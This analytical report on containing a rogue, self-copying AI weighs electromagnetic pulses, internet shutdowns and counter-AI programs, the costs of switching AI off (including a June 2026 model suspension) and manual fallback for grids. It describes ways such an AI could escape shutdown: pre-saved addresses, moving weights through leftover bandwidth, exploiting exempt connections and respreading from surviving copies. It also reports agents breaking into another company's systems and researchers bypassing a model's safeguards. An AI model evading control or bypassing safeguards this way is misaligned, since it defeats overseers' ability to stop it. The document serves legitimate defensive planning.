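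He gives what he calls an extreme example of a worldwide effect. The Earth has about 150 million square kilometres of land. If each burst covers 100,000 square kilometres, it would take about 150 bursts to cover a tenth of the land and 1,500 to cover all of it. The 150 bursts would be enough only if every important copy were in the chosen tenth.

### What would have to be true for a pulse to work

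Vermeer argues that a pulse would be a workable response only under four assumptions:

1. It would damage or disrupt enough of the equipment that the AI depends on.
2. The United States would have enough suitable weapons and the means to deliver them.
3. It would harm the AI more than it harmed people's ability to survive and fight back.
4. Other nuclear-armed states would not respond with a massive nuclear attack of their own.

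Only setting off a pulse would show how much damage it would do. The main direct evidence comes from nuclear tests in the early 1960s, described in Power Magazine's *EMP Threat Real but Limited, EPRI Says in Much-Anticipated Report*. An American test in 1962, 900 miles from Hawaii, knocked out 36 strings of streetlights and set off burglar alarms. Soviet tests in Kazakhstan reportedly damaged communications and power supplies. Electronics have changed so much since then that these results are a poor guide to the effects on a modern data centre.

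The United States has several thousand nuclear warheads, so using 150 is conceivable, but those warheads would need suitable designs and delivery vehicles. Vermeer assumes that the country has, or could acquire, enough for a small set of targets, such as all of one nation's data centres. The bursts for a worldwide pulse also couldn't all happen at once, because the atmosphere needs an unknown interval to recover after each one. Any copies of the AI that survived the first bursts might have time to react.

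A pulse would cripple the power, telecommunications and computers that people would need in order to keep fighting. If the AI had shielded robots or could restore itself from backups, the attack might leave people weaker than the AI.

Using the weapons abroad "would look exactly like a preemptive nuclear strike" to other governments. Vermeer warns that even US partners might respond in kind. The United States could reduce the danger by explaining its intentions beforehand, but other governments would have to believe the explanation and accept severe damage to their own infrastructure. Seeking their agreement would also remove the option's main attraction, that one country can use it quickly and alone.

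Vermeer thinks it may be extremely unlikely that all four assumptions would hold, especially for a worldwide pulse. If responders know where the targets are, he expects other measures to be better, such as cutting power to a cluster of data centres or a region.

### Estimates of the damage to the power grid

How much a pulse would harm people depends largely on how well the electricity grid could withstand it, and experts disagree about that. In a three-year study, EPRI (2019) modelled pulses over the United States and tested equipment in the laboratory, particularly protective relays, which detect faults and disconnect lines before equipment is damaged. It concluded that a pulse could cause a regional blackout but not a nationwide grid failure, and would do little damage to large transformers.

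According to EPRI Journal's *New EPRI Research Outlines Possible Impacts and How to Protect Against Them*, a moderately powerful first pulse would damage or disrupt about 5% of the relays at the ends of transmission lines, and a more severe one about 15%. The third pulse could black out several states. A later study, EPRI's *Updated Late-Time High-Altitude Electromagnetic Pulse (E3 HEMP) Transformer Thermal Assessment* (2022), examined a single burst over the worst location. It estimated that 8 or 49 transformers would be at risk, depending on the model of the pulse, and concluded that hundreds were unlikely to fail immediately.

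Some earlier reports had predicted that a blackout would last for months and kill up to nine in ten Americans. According to Utility Dive, Randy Horton, who manages EPRI's research on the subject, said its results did not support these predictions. EPRI expected recovery to take about as long as after other large blackouts, but only if power companies had protected their equipment against the first pulse. In November 2020, companies working with EPRI were trying out such protection at 19 substations and had finished the work at one.

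The Electromagnetic Defense Task Force, a group of military, government, academic and industry experts, argues in its *Technical Review of Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) Report* (2019) that EPRI's estimates are far too low. It objects that EPRI studied only the transmission network, leaving out power stations and local distribution, and assumed an attacker would use one weapon under conditions that don't produce the strongest pulse. Earlier tests for a commission set up by Congress also found that relays began to fail at about a third of the voltage EPRI reported.

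The task force compares EPRI's forecast with the 2003 blackout, which left about 50 million people without electricity after overgrown trees touched power lines. EPRI's model predicts that a nuclear pulse would disconnect only about 40% as much demand as that blackout did in the same eastern grid.

In the task force's earlier *Electromagnetic Defense Task Force (EDTF) 2018 Report*, Stuckenberg, Woolsey and DeMaio (2018) claim that most experts expect a disabled grid to stay down for weeks to months. They also warn that, without help, some nuclear power stations would have roughly 16 hours of battery power to cool their reactors and spent fuel.

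Both sides have a stake in the answer. Power companies help fund EPRI and could have to pay for protection, while the task force campaigns for more of it. EPRI's laboratory results are good evidence about the equipment it tested, although the lower voltages in the commission's tests remain unexplained. The task force is right that those results do not cover the whole grid. Horton has said much the same, noting that a pulse would hit everything, not just the transmission system.

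Neither estimate is for the attack Vermeer describes. EPRI's forecast is for one burst, so we can't rely on it for the 50 to 100 needed to cover the contiguous United States with a strong field. But greater damage would not make the pulse a better choice. Most shielded data centres would probably keep running on their generators if the damage were mild. Severe damage might stop them once their fuel ran out, but hospitals and the cooling systems of nuclear power stations could fail for the same reason.

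### Why the internet has no single off switch

Shutting down the internet would prevent the rogue AI from copying itself to new places and keep existing copies from coordinating, without destroying computers as a pulse would. This would be difficult because nobody runs the internet as a whole. It consists of separately managed networks, about 200,000 by Vermeer's count, that carry one another's traffic. He considers interfering with how data is routed, with the domain name system, and with the physical connections.

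To route data between networks, each network sends its neighbours a list of the addresses it can reach, and they pass the information on. A group of very large companies forms the backbone of the internet. If they all withdrew their routes at once, almost the whole internet would become unreachable. But no published list of these companies exists, and most are probably based outside the United States, so the US government would need control of many foreign firms at once. Monitoring systems would detect the change and might reverse it automatically. A capable AI might also find new routes through smaller networks.

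The domain name system turns names that people can remember into the numeric addresses that computers use. Twelve operators run the 13 root servers at the top of the system, with nearly 2,000 copies around the world. Nine of the operators are based in the United States, and the others are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. Vermeer therefore suggests that interfering with this system might be the most practical way for the United States to disrupt the internet.

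Shutting down the root servers is the shutdown Washington could most easily arrange, but it might not affect the AI much. Many other computers keep local copies of the root servers' information, so it would be about a day before most lookups failed. An AI that had saved the numeric addresses it needed would not have to look up names. People would have more trouble, since few know their bank's numeric address.

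Data also has to pass through physical equipment. Networks connect at exchange points, and undersea cables reportedly carry more than 99% of the traffic between continents. There are more than 1,000 exchange points and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables. A small share of them carries most of the traffic, so disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and some important groups of cables would cause severe disruption. Data could still travel by satellite, over connections within countries and through private links built by large technology companies. A complete disconnection would take thousands of people at hundreds of sites, which Vermeer considers impossible in the time available.

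Even a successful internet shutdown would contain a rogue AI without eradicating it. Each copy could keep running on its machine and might still control equipment connected to that machine. People would then have to find and delete the copies, and Vermeer points out that they would have to coordinate this work without the internet. A shutdown would therefore slow the removal of old copies as well as the creation of new ones. Any copies that survived could start spreading again when service returned.

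### Iran's internet shutdown in 2026

Single countries can cut themselves off from the internet much more thoroughly, as Iran did in 2026. The authorities restricted access during protests in January and imposed a near-total shutdown when the United States and Israel attacked on 28 February. The shutdown lasted 88 days, according to *The Internet as a Tool of Wartime Governance in Iran* (Amjadi, 2026).

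The shutdown affected almost everyone in Iran, roughly 90 million people according to Los Angeles Times' *Iranians are back online after a months-long shutdown* (2026). For almost all of the first 52 days, traffic across Iran's borders stayed below 1% of its earlier average, according to Radio Slobodna Evropa's *Obustava interneta dodatno otežava život Irancima usred rata*. Iran's government needed no other country's consent because it was restricting connections on its own territory. A government trying to shut down the global internet would lack that authority over most of it.

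The authorities deliberately allowed much of the remaining access. They kept a list of favoured institutions, companies and individuals who could still connect, and later sold access to business owners and academics under the name Internet Pro. EconoTimes' *Bitcoin Activity in Iran Recovered Above 75% of Baseline During Shutdown* (2026) reports that a measure of Bitcoin activity in Iran rose from roughly 20% of its earlier level near the start of the shutdown to more than 75% by the end. This suggests that some users could still get small amounts of data through, but it doesn't show that ordinary households could reach their accounts.

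A rogue AI could use such gaps. Messages between its copies would be tiny compared with video, and even a model's weights might fit through. If a country normally exchanged one terabit a second with the outside world, 1% of that capacity could carry a one-terabyte model in about 13 minutes, assuming nobody else was using it. Most governments would also want to exempt their armed forces and emergency services from a shutdown, and the AI could try to use any connection they left open.

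NetBlocks, an organisation that monitors internet access, estimated that the shutdown had caused losses of about $1.8 billion after 48 days, according to Iran International's *Iran internet blackout at 48 days, NetBlocks cites $1.8 billion economic hit* (2026). That is roughly $38 million a day. Radio Slobodna Evropa reported that Afshin Kolahi of Iran's Chamber of Commerce put direct losses at $30 million to $40 million a day, and indirect losses at $70 million to $80 million. At his rate, direct losses over 88 days would be $2.6 billion to $3.5 billion. He also estimated that 300,000 to 500,000 people working for small businesses were at risk of losing their jobs.

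Internet use recovered more slowly than connections. When access began to return in late May, connectivity was back to about 86% of its earlier level but traffic to only around 40%, according to the Los Angeles Times. A worldwide shutdown would cost far more than Iran's, and to be as thorough, it would need the cooperation of nearly every government where a copy of the AI might be running.

### AI programs that compete with the copies or delete them

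Vermeer thinks counter-AI programs are relatively more likely to work than an electromagnetic pulse or an internet shutdown, though he calls them highly speculative. They would spread through computer networks as the rogue AI did, so responders would not have to locate every copy first. One version would use up the computing power the AI needs, and the other would find and remove its copies.

Vermeer calls the programs that use up computing power "digital vermin", a concept he credits to his RAND colleague Edward Geist. They would copy themselves from computer to computer and occupy each one with useless calculations, leaving the rogue AI less capacity to act. To keep up with the AI, they would have to change their own code as they encountered new systems and defences.

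The vermin would also slow down everyone else's work on those computers. A hospital's server might be as unusable with the vermin on it as with the rogue AI. Vermeer says the vermin should ideally have a kill switch so that people could remove them afterwards, but he treats it as optional because the AI might discover the switch and use it against the vermin. Without one, responders would have released self-replicating software that they couldn't recall, and they might have to remove it as well as the AI.

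The programs that remove copies, which Vermeer calls hunter/killer AI, would have to break into the same machines as the rogue AI, defeat it while it defended itself, and stay under human control. He suspects that a program can't both win and stay under control. One that waits for permission before each action may be too slow, while one with enough freedom to win may not stop when told to. Governments could give hunter/killer AI an important advantage by running it on entire data centres, whereas the rogue AI might have only the machines it could break into.

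Past incidents give some reason to doubt that a hunter program would be effective or stay under control. The Mozi kill switch left thousands of devices infected, even though the botnet could not adapt to resist it. OpenAI took a week to realise that its own agents had broken into Hugging Face. A hunter program would have explicit permission to break into computers, so its operators might find it even harder to notice when it had gone too far.

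Vermeer suggests starting with counter-AI programs, then adding an internet shutdown to limit further spread, and using the pulse as a last resort. These measures could interfere with one another. Counter-AI programs need a working network, so an internet shutdown could stop them from reaching the copies and cut them off from the data centres that give them their advantage. A pulse might then destroy those data centres.

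### Whether military force would be enough

Suleyman says that stopping his hypothetical system would require military-grade intervention, which suggests that such intervention would work. Vermeer gives reason to doubt this if the system has spread worldwide. He concludes that existing technical tools may not be effective against such a system, even if the threat were clear and the authorities were willing to accept great damage. If ordinary means failed, military action might be necessary but still not stop the system.

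Of his three options, only the pulse is always military. An internet shutdown would be an ordinary measure if network operators closed their routes or root servers on a lawful order from their own governments, but military-grade if the United States attacked foreign networks whose owners had refused. Hunter programs could be either, depending on whether the computers' owners had agreed to let them in.

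Vermeer's pessimism is most justified for the most capable systems. For example, shutting down the domain name system might stop an AI that depends on it, but an AI that limited would probably not be dangerous enough to justify the disruption. An AI dangerous enough to justify the shutdown would be more likely to find a way round it.

Vermeer is also judging what one country could do alone, with no time to consult others. Governments that had agreed on plans in advance could disconnect suspect networks and cut power to data centres on their own territory, and warn one another before doing anything that might look like an attack. He thinks such coordinated responses could avoid much of the damage that unilateral global action would cause. Companies, utilities and police could carry out most of them, so ordinary means might achieve more than military force, even against a system that has spread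 worldwide.

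## How much society depends on AI, and what turning it off costs

Whoever shuts down an AI system has to weigh the danger it poses against the loss of the services that depend on it. That loss depends partly on how the shutdown is done, because suspending one model affects its users, while closing a network affects everyone connected to it.

### Advice, action and shared infrastructure

In the mildest form of dependence, AI advises people who could do the work without it. During a colonoscopy, for instance, software can mark possible polyps on the screen while the doctor decides what to remove. If the software fails, the doctor can carry on, though perhaps with a higher risk of missing a polyp. Similarly, Britain's National Energy System Operator uses machine-learning forecasts of solar output from the nonprofit Open Climate Fix. Without them, it could use less accurate forecasts and keep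 more backup generation running, which would cost money but shouldn't cause a blackout.

In other services, AI acts and people supervise. Mastercard said in 2024 that its fraud-scoring software helped banks assess 143 billion card payments a year, and that a new version took less than 50 milliseconds for each. The bank's computers use the score to approve or decline the payment, and staff review only a small share of cases. At about 4,500 payments a second, spending one minute on each would require more than 270,000 people working at any moment. A bank that lost the software would therefore have to use simpler automatic rules and accept more fraud or more wrongly refused payments.

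Some services use no AI but would fail if someone cut off the computers or networks they share with it. In July 2022, a faulty network change at Rogers, a Canadian telecommunications company, disconnected more than 12 million customers for about a day. Debit payments stopped across the country, and some people could not reach the emergency services. Rogers' engineers relied on the same network to talk to one another, which slowed the repair. The failure did not involve AI, but a government that shut down a national network to contain a rogue AI system could expect similar effects.

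AI does not yet directly control most essential operations. Conventional software balances supply and demand on the power grid from second to second, and human operators take over in emergencies. Bank ledgers and telephone and internet routing also rely mainly on conventional software. In hospitals, AI mostly reads images and drafts notes, while doctors and nurses treat patients.

The AI that does act, such as fraud scoring, usually runs on small specialised models rather than the general-purpose models behind agents. A developer could suspend a general-purpose model without affecting the specialised ones, but a power cut at a data centre that hosts both kinds would stop both.

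Charlotte Wilson of the security company Check Point says in ITPro's *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* that AI is now on phones, laptops and networks, and "you'd have to find all of it before you could shut it down". That is a good objection to switching off all AI, but responders to a rogue system need to stop only that system and any machines or models it could move to.

### Why adoption figures don't measure dependence

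About a fifth of American firms use AI. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) put the share between 17% and 20% from December 2025 to May 2026. The share had reached about 22% by July, up from 18% eight months earlier, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis' *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026) and Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026).

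Estimates of AI use vary a great deal depending on what is counted. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, found that 18% of firms used AI in at least one business function around the end of 2025. These firms accounted for 32% of employment, because large firms use AI more. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that in a different survey, of individuals, about 41% said they used generative AI for work.

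AI agents are spreading mainly in large companies. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), a McKinsey survey published in August, found that 40% of organisations with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share among smaller organisations stayed at 22%.

None of these numbers measures what would happen if the AI stopped. A restaurant that writes its adverts with a chatbot counts as one adopter, and so does a bank that can't approve payments without a model. The effect of a shutdown depends on how much of a service would fail, how soon, and how long it would take to restore the service by other means. A firm can also answer "no" to a survey and still depend on AI through a supplier, or run its own systems in a data centre that also runs AI.

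The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports on a Goldman Sachs survey of 2,473 small-business owners who had been through the bank's training programme. Of these owners, 86% used AI, but only 15% had fully integrated it into their core operations. Both figures may be too high for small businesses in general, because graduates of a business programme are probably keener on new technology than most owners.

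Among small businesses that used AI, 78% told the U.S. Chamber of Commerce that limiting access would slow their growth and 75% that it would hurt their profits, according to Texas Border Business' *How Digital Innovation Is Reshaping U.S. Small Businesses* (2026). The Chamber is a business lobby that campaigns against restrictions, and slower growth is a much milder harm than closing. Still, the answers suggest that many owners would oppose a long shutdown even if they could survive it.

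### The suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026, the US government caused a developer to switch off a widely available model worldwide. The reason was fear of misuse, not a loss of control, but the suspension is the best available evidence of what users do when a leading model becomes unavailable.

On Tuesday 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small number of organisations for defensive cybersecurity. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time that Friday, the company received a US government order to deny both models to all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). NDTV's *90 Minutes To Shutdown* reported that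 the company had about 90 minutes to comply.

The order covered foreigners inside the United States as well as abroad, so blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time. It therefore disabled both models for everyone, including Americans. Its older models, such as Claude Opus 4.8, kept running.

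The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic replied that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but it named the models it had tested, so others could check the claim.

The order's legal basis was an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department tell a particular company that it now needs a licence to export something. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the letter cited a rule on military-intelligence uses in certain countries and a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technology. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes the order as the first known use of American export controls against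 a particular frontier model. According to S&P Global (2026), the official in charge of the controls later told Congress that no other agency had reviewed the order or needed to.

The order's legality is doubtful. Export rules treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export, but only if the technology itself is released. Harvard Law Review points out that Fable 5's users receive answers but never see the weights or the code, and that the department has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The government could reply that a rival could train a copycat model on large numbers of answers. A company challenged the order in court on 23 June, but access returned about a week later.

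On 26 June, the Commerce Department allowed a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees to use Mythos 5 again, but Fable 5 stayed off, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The government lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day, according to Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). The public had been without Fable 5 for almost 19 days.

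The model also came back with a new filter. Anthropic says the filter blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but it also stops more harmless coding requests than before and passes them to Opus 4.8.

### How users coped

Most users seem to have gone back to the models they had used the week before. The Next Web reported that developers trying out Fable 5 returned to GPT-5.5 or earlier Claude models, which it considered a significant step down for programming. In Mint's *Indian AI startups confront new risks after Anthropic pulls Fable 5*, Suvrankar Datta, who leads a health AI laboratory at Ashoka University in India, said his team dropped its plan to test the model on medical questions and moved "back to Opus 4.8 completely". Astroyogi, an Indian astrology company, could switch more easily because it already sent different tasks to different providers.

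NDTV described a shock to thousands of businesses, but the people it quoted mostly talked about what such a shutdown could do. Gartner, which sells advice on such risks, judged the immediate effect limited in *Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Suspensions Are a Sovereignty Warning Bell* (2026) because the model had been public for only three days. Anthropic said it had deployed the model to "hundreds of millions of people", but that figure includes everyone who could use it, so it doesn't show how many had come to rely on it.

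Demand for Fable 5 was modest even after it returned. In August, the payments company Ramp published spending records from 70,000 businesses. They showed that Fable 5 brought in 11% of Anthropic's revenue from business customers, far less than Opus 4.8, Gizmodo reported. Price explains at least part of this, but many companies evidently did not need the newest model.

The organisations with access to Mythos 5 may have lost more. They were using it to find and fix weaknesses in software, and for two weeks they had to use weaker tools. An order to switch off the most capable models would also take them away from people defending against a rogue system, who could then have the same problem on a larger scale. OpenAI and Hugging Face, for example, both use AI to detect intrusions.

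The suspension shows that a developer can withdraw a new model worldwide within hours, with little disruption to most users when the previous model still works. It is poor evidence of what would happen if a developer withdrew a model that companies had used for years. Akshat Jain, who founded a property technology company, told Mint that after a month people would have built workflows, assembled teams and assigned budgets around Fable 5, and the consequences would have been much worse.

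It also provides little evidence about the effects of losing several models at once. If Anthropic had had to switch off Opus 4.8 as well, its customers would have needed another company's model, with different strengths and ways of using tools. If every leading developer had received the same order, many customers could have turned only to open-weight models or their own staff.

### When shared software fails without warning

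Two large outages are a better measure of the damage caused by suddenly losing embedded technology. They are evidence mainly about services that share infrastructure with AI, because neither outage was an AI failure.

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that made Windows computers crash and kept many of them from restarting. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. By then, Microsoft estimated, 8.5 million computers, less than 1% of all Windows machines, had crashed. Technicians had to repair many of them by hand, one at a time, and CrowdStrike's customers needed six days to get about 97% of the affected software running again.

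Parametrix, a company that insures against technology outages, estimated the direct losses of the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, at $5.4 billion. Health care lost the most, about $1.9 billion, followed by banking. Delta Air Lines cancelled around 7,000 flights over five days, partly because its system for assigning crews could not catch up with the backlog. Delta estimated its loss at about $500 million.

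The failure at Amazon's cloud business, AWS, on 20 October 2025 was shorter. Two automated programs updated an address record in the wrong order and left it empty, so other software could not find an important database service in northern Virginia. Customers of British banks and American payment apps, among many others, lost access to their accounts. Engineers restored the database in under three hours, but AWS needed about 15 hours to bring everything back because the systems that start new servers had become overwhelmed. CyberCube, which models such risks for insurers, estimated insured losses of $38 million to $581 million.

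In both cases, restoring the services took much longer than repairing the original fault. A government that cut off a data centre for an hour to stop an AI might therefore cause a day or more of disruption. The range of costs is wide, and the AWS figure excludes uninsured losses, so the two totals can't be compared directly.

A deliberate shutdown could do less harm than either outage if customers had notice, because they could finish urgent work, move to another provider and call in extra staff. But the AI might also learn of the shutdown and use the delay to spread. Responders dealing with a system that can copy itself may have to act without warning customers and accept harm closer to that of an outage.

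The larger uncertainty is how long a shutdown would last. AWS and CrowdStrike tried to restore service from the first minute, whereas responders to a rogue system would have to keep the machines off until they had checked them. A legal article published by Mondaq gives the example of an accountancy firm whose AI agent takes on new clients, runs compliance checks and sets up billing. The firm might tolerate losing the agent for a few days, but losing it for weeks or months could be disastrous.

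The firm would also probably bear the loss itself. According to Mondaq, Anthropic's standard terms let it suspend a service that has become unlawful to provide, and they exclude its liability for the consequences.

### How dependence grows

Society can come to depend more on AI even if the number of companies using it stays the same. When a company first introduces an AI system, it usually still has the people who did the work and the software they used, but it can lose both over the following years. In the Goldman Sachs survey, 84% of the owners who used AI reported no change in their workforce because of it, and 6% had cut jobs. Most of these businesses therefore still have people who could take the work back.

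Keeping older systems as backups is expensive. British telephone companies, for example, plan to retire the copper landline network by the end of January 2027. A copper line carries its own power, so a simple telephone on it works in a blackout, but its digital replacement needs electricity in the home. Closing the old network saves each company money but removes a backup that the public rarely needed. A hospital or bank likewise saves money but loses a backup when it stops maintaining the software its AI replaced.

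Faster work creates a different problem, because an organisation may keep every skill it needs and still have too few people to do the work without AI. If the accountancy firm's agent lets it take on ten times as many clients, the original staff can serve only a tenth of them by hand. There have long been too many card payments for people to process by hand.

The last change is that many organisations come to rely on the same few suppliers. Darren Guccione, who runs the software company Keeper Security, told ITPro that small companies are more likely than large ones to depend on the same frontier models. A report cited by Mint found that 47% of AI startups in India build products on existing models, while 13% work on the underlying infrastructure. Antena 3's *După blocarea Mythos, Anthropic a oprit accesul la un nou model AI* reported that the European Commission and a British minister spoke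 of a need to rely less on American technology after the June suspension.

A company that buys from several vendors may not know whether their products use the same model, or whether models from different developers run in the same data centre. Greenberg Traurig advised clients to look for sales platforms, coding tools and internal programs that sent requests to Fable 5 without any employee choosing it, because some software switches to the newest model automatically.

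### Do people lose the skill?

The best-known evidence of lost skill comes from colonoscopy. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI for detecting polyps at the end of 2021. They focused on examinations done without AI, and compared how often 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in the three months before the introduction and the three months after.

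| Examinations | Number | At least one adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, without AI | 648 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, with AI | 734 | 25.3% |

The detection rate without AI fell by 6 percentage points, or about a fifth (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5 points). The researchers suggested that doctors who get used to the software may search less attentively when it is off. If so, a hospital that lost its AI would for a time do worse than before it bought the system.

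However, the study does not prove that AI caused the decline. It did not randomly assign patients to be examined with or without AI, so the groups may have differed in ways that affect how many have adenomas. The centres also carried out 1,382 examinations in the second period, 74% more than in the first, and doctors may miss more adenomas when they are busier.

The last row of the table adds to the doubt. Randomised trials have generally found that this kind of software raises detection, but in these centres the detection rate was lower with AI than before AI was introduced. Something other than the absence of the software on the day probably lowered the rate. A loss of skill large enough to outweigh the software's help could explain the drop, but so could a heavier workload or a change in the patients.

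Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built over thousands of examinations, so the decline may reflect a change of habit that doctors could reverse within weeks once they knew the software was gone. Doctors who train with AI from the start are a greater concern because they may never acquire the skill, and a study of experienced doctors can't measure that.

### Whether dependence makes restraint impossible

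Barnett treats dependence on AI as a political obstacle to restraining it, separate from technical obstacles such as the spread of chips. As AI becomes part of the economy, the armed forces and daily life, the most visible harms from restraining it grow. He thinks the dangers of continuing would probably outweigh those harms, but these would be immediate and certain, and voters would feel them first. Investors who have paid for data centres expecting further progress would also object.

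He also expects dependence and the political influence of AI companies to reinforce each other. A company whose product everyone needs has more power to resist regulation, and can use that power to spread the product further. Barnett rates societal dependence as "difficult" to reverse, but the release of a dangerous model as "almost impossible". People can retrain staff and rebuild older systems, given enough time and money.

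His main remedy is to stop developing more dangerous models but let people keep using existing ones. That would preserve most of the services described above and make restraint much easier to accept. But it works only as a precaution, because if the dangerous system is already running on a model that businesses use every day, responders can't leave that model on to protect those businesses.

The strongest reply to Barnett is that people may depend on AI in general without depending on any one model. In June, companies replaced Fable 5 within days because they had several alternatives of similar quality. When suppliers are interchangeable, a government can order one to stop without preventing that supplier's customers from working. Competition has so far kept several AI developers close in quality.

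Switching models is harder for more important services. Gartner advised companies not to rely on Anthropic's automatic switch to older models, and to pause any work where lower quality or different safety behaviour would be unacceptable. It said work that needed the most advanced abilities might return to people instead of going to a weaker model. A hospital or bank may also have to test the replacement and show regulators that it is safe, which would take longer than 90 minutes.

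There may also be too little spare computing capacity. If a developer with a third of the market had to stop, its competitors would need enough chips to handle 50% more work than they do now. They could ration access and give hospitals priority over less urgent users, but only if they knew which customers were which.

Having several suppliers helps least when they share a weakness. It would not protect customers from a power cut at a data centre that two developers both rent, or from an order that covers every model above a certain level of ability. A rogue agent could switch suppliers, so responders might have to ask all of them to suspend service at once, which would leave customers without an alternative too.

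## Keeping essential services running without AI

A service can keep running after its AI is switched off if people can run it by hand or with simpler automation, which is called fallback operation. The better the fallback works, the less harm a shutdown of the AI does. For example, a water company that stops using AI to schedule its pumps still has the pumps, the pipes and the staff, so its customers lose their water only if nobody can run the pumps another way.

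### Handing over from AI to people

Before an emergency, a water company needs to list every system that uses AI. Managers might remember the pump scheduler but forget that a contractor's software uses a model to set the chlorine dose. For each system, the list should record what the AI can change, what other equipment relies on its output and who can take over.

In an emergency, staff isolate the AI by blocking its commands, but leave the sensors and alarms connected so they can still see what is happening. Control has to pass to something else at the same moment. Simple automation, such as a float switch that starts a pump when the water in a tank falls below a set level, can do much of the work, and people handle the rest. They also have to check how the AI left the equipment, because a valve it had half closed will stay half closed.

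People and float switches usually can't manage as much as the AI did. The company may therefore have to reduce demand, perhaps by asking factories to use less water, and run at lower capacity until it can restore its normal systems.

Staff should restore systems only from copies they know to be clean. The latest backup may already contain the fault, and a few leftover files can undo a clean-up, as happened at OpenAI in July 2026. Reconnecting one site at a time limits the damage if staff have missed something.

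### A power grid that loses its AI

Suppose a national grid operator uses AI to forecast demand and the output of wind and solar farms, and for dispatch (deciding how much each power station should generate). Most grids still use conventional software for dispatch, so the example is somewhat ahead of current practice.

If the AI stops at noon, the power stays on. Grid operators first stop receiving new forecasts. The last forecast remains useful for an hour or two, but it won't account for cloud that arrives early. They also stop receiving new dispatch instructions, so they keep to the last schedule and correct it with older software or by telephone.

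Fast automatic equipment that needs no AI keeps the grid stable. Europe's grids run at 50 hertz, or 50 cycles of alternating current a second. When demand exceeds supply, the frequency falls, and governors on power station turbines raise output within seconds. If the frequency keeps falling, relays automatically disconnect groups of customers to keep the power on for the rest (load shedding). Other relays disconnect a faulty line within a fraction of a second. No person could react fast enough to do this work, because a fault at a generator in Madrid "can immediately be felt in Barcelona or Lisbon", as the engineer Paul Cuffe told Euronews (2025).

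Without good forecasts, grid operators need more generating capacity in reserve. Suppose, for illustration, that they expect 20 gigawatts from wind and sun, and that their typical forecasting error is 5% with AI and 10% without it. If they hold reserves of three times the typical error, they need 6 gigawatts without AI instead of 3. To provide the extra reserve, they could run more gas-fired stations below full output or hold back some wind and solar generation. If that weren't enough, they would have to ask large factories to use less electricity.

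People ran power grids without AI for decades, so there is no fixed limit on how long they could do it again. Staff would probably tire before the equipment failed. Staffing one control-room desk around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or about four people working 40 hours each. If manual operation needed twice as many desks, the same people would have to work about 80 hours a week, which they might manage for a week or two but not for months. With extra trained staff and older forecasting software, operators could continue indefinitely at a higher cost.

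### The Iberian blackout of April 2025

Restarting a grid that has collapsed completely is a harder problem. The grids of Spain and Portugal collapsed this way at 12:33 on 28 April 2025, though AI was not the cause. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, summarises the findings of a 49-member expert panel in *28 April 2025 Blackout*. The panel blamed a combination of factors that made the voltage in Spain rise quickly, so that generators disconnected one after another.

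The collapse took less than half a minute, too fast for people to prevent. Spain's operators manually controlled some of the devices that lower voltage, called shunt reactors. According to ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), about 58% of the reactors' capacity was in use at 12:32, and the operators had no time to connect the rest. A grid that fell back from automatic to manual voltage control would have the same weakness.

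Automatic load shedding began in Spain and Portugal within seconds but failed to stop the collapse, according to Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout* (2025). It acted fast enough, but it was designed for a shortage of generation, and the problem was high voltage. Disconnecting customers reduces the load on the lines, which tends to raise the voltage further. Other relays cut the lines to France, and the rest of Europe kept its power except for a small area near the Spanish border.

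Most power stations need electricity to start, for their pumps, fans and controls. A restart from total blackout, called a black start, therefore begins with the few that can start without it, which in Spain were hydroelectric stations. Each one supplies a small separate section of the grid, called an island. Operators then add customers gradually, because too much demand at once would lower the frequency and stop the station again. Ortiz Noval writes in *Zero power on the grid. Now what?* that e-distribución, which distributes electricity to 10.6 million Spanish customers, could at first add only 25 or 50 megawatts at a time. When two islands are stable, operators match their frequencies and join them.

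Spain also had help from its neighbours. It re-energised a line from France after 11 minutes and its connection with Morocco after half an hour, according to ENTSO-E (2025). By 15:30, eight electrical islands were running in Spain, Power Peak Digest reported. Portugal waited longer because its two black-start stations started only after earlier attempts failed.

| Time | Progress |
|---|---|
| 12:33 | Spain and Portugal lose all power |
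| 12:44 | First line between France and Spain working again |
| 14:00 | e-distribución has reconnected 1% of its customers |
| 16:11 and 17:26 | Portugal's two black-start stations start successfully |
| About 22:00 | e-distribución has reconnected 50% |
| 00:22 | Portugal's transmission grid fully restored |
| 02:00 | e-distribución has reconnected 74% |
| About 04:00 | Spain's transmission grid fully restored |
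| 11:00 | e-distribución has reconnected 99% |

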